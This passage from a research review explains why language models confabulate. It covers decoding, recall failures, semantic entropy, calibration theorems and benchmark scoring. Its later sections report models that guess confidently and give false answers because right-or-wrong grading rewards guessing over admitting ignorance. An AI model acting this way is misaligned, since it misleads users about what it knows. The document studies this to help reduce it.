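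In the *Inside-Out* experiments, a single answer sampled at a temperature of 1 was correct 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Random sampling therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, but the models still got 79% of the questions wrong with greedy decoding.

At temperature zero, a model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so an error there means a wrong token scored highest. Sampling noise therefore can't be the whole cause of confabulation.

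Greedy decoding can cause a different kind of error, because picking the highest-scoring token at each step can lead to a less probable answer overall. To measure this effect, Gekhman and colleagues chose the most probable complete answer from their 1,000 samples, but accuracy rose only to 22.3%. Using the probe to choose raised it to 23.7%, or to 32.0% if they added the correct answer when it was missing from the samples. Most of the errors therefore came from the model's probabilities rather than from greedy decoding.

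### Errors that start with the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models (270 million to 72 billion parameters) the first token of the correct answer and let them continue with greedy decoding. They left out single-token answers, since the hint would give away the whole answer. The hint corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

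The correct first token had often ranked close behind the one the model produced. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the correct token had originally ranked between second and fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

A hint also narrows the possible answers, so a correct reply doesn't prove the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with equally probable wrong ones that suited the same type of answer. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests they had some information about the answer. But the models rarely found the correct first token in a search without the answer key, because they ranked their own wrong one higher.

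In longer answers, one false claim can lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that errors build up faster in larger models.

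The larger model was less likely to make an error after either kind of claim, which that ratio does not show. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. Some runs of errors may also occur because an answer has moved on to an obscure topic. Chakrabarti tried to control for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but such answers can still have an easy part and a hard part.

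Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer six models away from tokens whose probabilities differed unusually between the stronger model and the one being steered. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. The result supports the idea that early choices affect later ones, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Neither this experiment nor the first-token hints explain why a model gave the wrong token a higher probability than the right one.

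### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A model that is unsure may give different answers each time. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used this variation to detect errors in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated

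H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of group c. If all the answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a correct one 79% of the time. This fell to 69% when they treated different wordings as different answers. They noted that the method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

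Semantic entropy is still a common baseline for hallucination detectors, and the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes it. Later work has shown that it can miss many false claims. In Chakrabarti's tests, it was 28–34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims. The models seemed more certain about what came next after they had produced a false claim.

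*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) described errors that models make with high certainty despite knowing the answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied these errors further in *HACK*, using versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. They counted an answer as known if a model gave it in all six attempts, one of which used greedy decoding. They then put the questions with known answers in a different prompt, again with greedy decoding, and the models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of them wrong. Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt began by telling it to be truthful and accurate.

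Between 9% and 43% of these errors counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For one Mistral model in the earlier study, the cut-off for high certainty was a first-token probability of only about 0.5. In the chat version of that model, however, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9, which is a failure of calibration as well as recall.

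The high-certainty errors were also more likely to recur when the prompt changed. For Llama, on questions from Google searches, different prompts shared 25.7% of these errors, compared with 5.1% for random selections of equal size from all its errors on known answers. Random token sampling can't explain these errors, because decoding was greedy and the errors recurred across prompts.

Simhi and colleagues tested the distinction between known and unknown facts by steering the models' activations towards those typical of correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts but only 5–7% of those on unknown ones.

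Interference could produce errors that vary or repeat. If it makes a wrong answer slightly more likely than the correct one, the model will switch between them from sample to sample. If it makes the wrong answer much more likely, the model will repeat it confidently. Whether an error varies therefore shows how strongly the model favours the wrong answer, but doesn't identify the cause.

### Competing answers, weak cues and poor routing

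Mixing at readout predicts that the correct answer is present in the model but a wrong answer scores higher. There is now good evidence that the correct answer is often present. But at least two other mechanisms would also make a model give a wrong answer when it has stored the correct one. The question may activate the fact less strongly than the text in which the model learned it. Or the information may not reach the layer or token position where the answer forms. Fine-tuning can damage recall in either way, by making a model attend less to a name or by shifting the representations of old facts.

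In an invented example, the correct answer scores 10 and its closest rival scores 7 when the model has the Wikipedia text, but the model gives the rival answer when it sees only the question.

| Cause of the error | Correct answer's score | Rival's score | Correct answer's signal in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor interferes | 10 | 12 | Strong |
| The question is a weak cue | 5 | 7 | Weak |
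| The model routes the fact poorly | 5 | 7 | Strong |

These causes may occur together, since it takes less interference to overwhelm a weak signal. Interference can lower the correct answer's score as well as raise the rival's. Comparing the same facts with and without the Wikipedia text would show which change is larger. Researchers could do this in Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. It had stored but failed to recall 32% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' study.

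An intervention would be more convincing. The researchers would have to weaken the competing fact at the subject's name and check that the correct answer returned more often than when they weakened an unrelated fact by the same amount. Removing the wrong answer from the output would not be enough, because the second-ranked answer would then win whatever had caused the error. To test for a weak cue, they could copy the subject's activations from the run with the Wikipedia text into the run without it. If the correct answer was readable at the subject's name but missing at the end of the question, they could test for poor routing by copying it to the end.

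The existing results support different explanations. Sok and colleagues' hints worked best when the correct token was a close competitor, as expected if mixing caused the errors. But the hints also corrected some errors in which that token ranked below the top thousand, and a weak cue or poor routing seems a more likely cause of those. Severe interference could also greatly lower an answer's rank, as it did in the narrowest of Ravfogel and colleagues' networks.

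Even on facts that they all knew, the models Simhi and colleagues tested mostly made different errors, with any two models sharing only 9–16% of their errors. Accidental overlap would produce this, but so would differences in training data and design. Researchers could remove those differences by comparing copies of one model trained from different random starts, as suggested for the overshadowing errors. They could then check whether each copy's wrong answers came from the facts that overlapped most in that copy.

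## Rewards for guessing and the calibration of answers

A model could avoid confabulating by outputting "I don't know", even when a wrong answer scores highest inside it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often answer anyway because learning to predict text leads them to make false statements, even if all the training text is true, and because most tests of language models then reward guessing. They published a revised version of this work, with new experiments, in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

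### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but not very useful.

For a model that generates text, Kalai and colleagues use a weak form of calibration that compares two frequencies:

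δ = | p̂(A) − p(A) |

Here A is the set of responses to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. The model produces a response from A with probability p̂(A), and the training text contains one with probability p(A). If these probabilities are equal, δ is zero.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the responses in A too little probability overall, it could improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities up by the same factor and scaling the rest down to fit. Training rewards better predictions, so it pushes the model towards that change.

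### Facts that appear once

The argument builds on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of such facts, and 20 million of them appear only once. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, then gives a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will not be in the training text.

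A calibrated model should therefore make new statements about 20% of the time. It can't tell which of them are true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all its new statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of training statements that appear once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones and n is the number of training statements. The theorem assumes that the training statements are true and independent of one another, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It covers a model that writes without a prompt.

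### From generating answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They imagine a test in which the model has to judge whether a response is valid. Half of the responses come from the training text, which contains no errors, and the other half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test by accepting a response if it would generate that response with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false responses. They proved that

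err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own responses that are false, err_valid is the share of the test it gets wrong and |V| is the number of valid responses. If the numbers differ between questions, the formula uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false response makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts one only if it generates that response with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share. The model can also fail by rejecting valid responses, which are those to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/|E|. If such low-probability responses are common in the training text, a calibrated model must generate low-probability responses just as often. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

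For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and the training text always answers such questions with a date. The best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No response is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

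A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. If it always said "I don't know", it would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model would always give a response that the training text never contains, so δ would be 1.

### The singleton rate

For random facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a bound that researchers can estimate from the training data. With a probability of at least 99%,

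err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N, the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the full formula gives a minimum of 18%. With a million examples, it gives a minimum of less than 8%, because the correction for sample size is much larger.

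The singleton rate estimates how often a question will be about a birthday that never appeared in the training data, so these errors need not be about the birthdays that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated learning method exists whose error rate is at most about s. Such a method could remember every fact in the training data, including those it saw only once. This statistical argument therefore does not imply that a model must get frequently seen facts wrong.

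Most references to papers and books appear several times, on authors' websites and in other papers' reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent them. They suggested that limited model capacity could be one reason models still do. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that "poor representations could be to blame", and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

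Their general theorem covers such failures because a poor model also does badly on the validity test. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of", because it doesn't use the "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence. On an equal mix of the two, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen. Interference could be another such limitation. If so, it would raise err_valid and therefore the minimum error rate.

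### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. They first trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0% to 50%.

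They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced false statements by about 40%, without making the model worse at completing facts when prompted. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote about them more often and guessed less often about others. This supports the theorem's claim that a model can make fewer errors by becoming less calibrated.

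However, the measure of false statements came from text in which the model generated its own subject, not from answers to users' questions about a particular person. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by 8–10%, but doing so late increased them. Miao and Kearns also found that the strength of the relationship between the singleton rate and false statements varied considerably with the model's type and capacity, so that rate alone can't predict how many errors a model will make.

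### Right-or-wrong grading

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. A model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays would gain about ten points for its correct guesses and lose none for the rest.

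Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error and telling the model so in the question. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows the average score for three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
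| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Some school exams have long used penalties like these, and so have specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add the penalties to the tests they already use to compare models, and to state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise declines.

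To see how common right-or-wrong grading is, they examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used it and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but admitting ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Ten tests is a small sample, and some of them came from a large collection that also includes questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But the ten include many of the tests whose results developers publish when they release a model.

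### Models that decline at different rates

In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and declined to answer about half.

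For the *Nature* version, the team ran a similar comparison and added a condition in which it told the models to make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

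The instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's error rate without changing its weights. It also made GPT-5-mini slightly more accurate than o4-mini, reversing their ranking. GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. So it would have correctly answered only about 9% of the questions it had declined, and declining them was usually sensible.

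Kalai and colleagues also tested whether right-or-wrong grading discourages developers from reducing errors. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The net score below is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rate is the share of correct answers minus the net score.

| Model | Correct, without check → with check | Wrong, without → with | Net score, without → with |
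|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer would therefore reject it if only accuracy counted, but adopt it if each error also lost one point.

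### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can weaken the calibration that pretraining produces. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and Vempala treat this loss of calibration as a consequence of reducing hallucinations. In a talk about the later work, Vempala instead blames post-training that scores "I don't know" as an error, which encourages confident guessing. Both explanations are possible, because a model can become miscalibrated either by declining to answer more often than writers do in its training text or by becoming too sure of its guesses. The GPT-4 results can't distinguish between them, because the model had to choose one of four options and so couldn't decline.

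The *Nature* experiments provide more recent evidence of overconfidence. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero on average when the instructions set a threshold of 75% or 90%, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. The models usually declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough.

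A measure of stated confidence may not detect confabulation. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still score perfectly on this measure by giving each answer 0% confidence.

### Error rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. When it launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a top score of 54 out of 100, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on a harder version released in October 2026.

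The company defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of all the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Claude would rank first if only correct answers counted, but Gemini would rank above it if each error lost more than about half a point.

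Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). These figures imply that the shares of questions answered correctly and incorrectly each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, which left the net score unchanged. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when unsure than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

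Artificial Analysis (2026) found that among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore greatly reduce false answers without giving up correct ones, though the result doesn't show whether OpenAI did this by changing how it rewarded the model.

Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on how they are run. The much larger gap between 4.2% and 51% probably reflects different questions and definitions, so only rates from the same test are worth comparing.

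### Objections and replies

The singleton bound applies to base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, since a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their explanation of errors in chatbots therefore depends mainly on the second half of their argument, about rewards.

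The evidence for that half is less direct. The consistency experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage one useful remedy, but it doesn't show that they cause today's models to guess. To show that, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different scoring rules and compare how often they confabulate, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Three of the four are current or former OpenAI employees, so they may have an interest in blaming tests that the whole industry uses. However, their claim about the best policy follows from simple arithmetic, and developers do use test scores to choose between versions of a model.

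Another objection is that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could contain (*Innovation*, 2026). By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The later theorem avoids part of this problem by starting from any division of responses into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real training text to raise models' error rate further.

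More training data may not solve the problem, because it may not reduce the share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays constant however large the data set becomes. Web search would help with published facts but not with questions that have no available answer, and right-or-wrong grading would still reward a guess when the search failed.

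Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that only a very capable model can know its own limits, arguing that this can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely it is to be right. This argument is strongest when the model lacks the knowledge entirely and weaker for facts it has stored but can't always recall.

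Stating the penalty also makes a test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users seldom say how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and continue to guess when it doesn't.

### Guessing and interference together

The singleton bound holds whether or not a model's features overlap, so it is compatible with interference. The bound concerns how often a model is wrong, while interference could affect which wrong answer it gives. Suppose a model has learned one person's birthday but has never seen the birthday of someone with a similar name. Overlap between the names could lead it to give the same date for both. This would hardly change the error rate, since a random date would be wrong 364 times out of 365. But the model would be much more confident than if it spread its probability over the whole year.

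Penalising errors should make a model decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, whereas removing interference should let it answer some of them correctly. The GPT-5-mini results fit the first prediction, because the model's error rate rose from 21% to 77% as it became more willing to answer, while its stored knowledge stayed the same. Interference might still explain why it couldn't recall some of the answers it declined to give.

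The accounts conflict over facts that a model has seen many times. If missing data were the main cause of confabulation, models should rarely get these facts wrong, and a fact's resemblance to others shouldn't matter. But Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had usually stored the facts they failed to recall. In Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, new facts damaged old ones more when their subjects had similar names. Rewards for guessing can explain why a model answers instead of declining in such cases, but not why the wrong answer scores highest. Interference is one possible explanation, as are weak cues and poor routing.

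Interference could also limit how much penalties help. Suppose it leads a model to assign a probability of 90% to a wrong answer and 5% to the correct one. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model would still give the wrong answer. Training with penalties would prevent the error only if the model learned to recognise cases where its confidence is misleading. Simhi and colleagues found high-certainty errors on known facts, which suggests that such cases exist, although nobody has shown that interference causes them.

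Researchers could test this using an open model and facts that appear often in its training data. They would collect the questions it gets wrong with high confidence, measure how much each fact overlaps with its closest competitors, and then penalize wrong answers during further training. If the remaining errors were mostly on the facts with the greatest overlap, that would suggest interference makes some false answers hard to remove by changing the rewards. If the model learned to decline questions about those facts as readily as the others, better scoring could prevent confabulations even without removing the interference.
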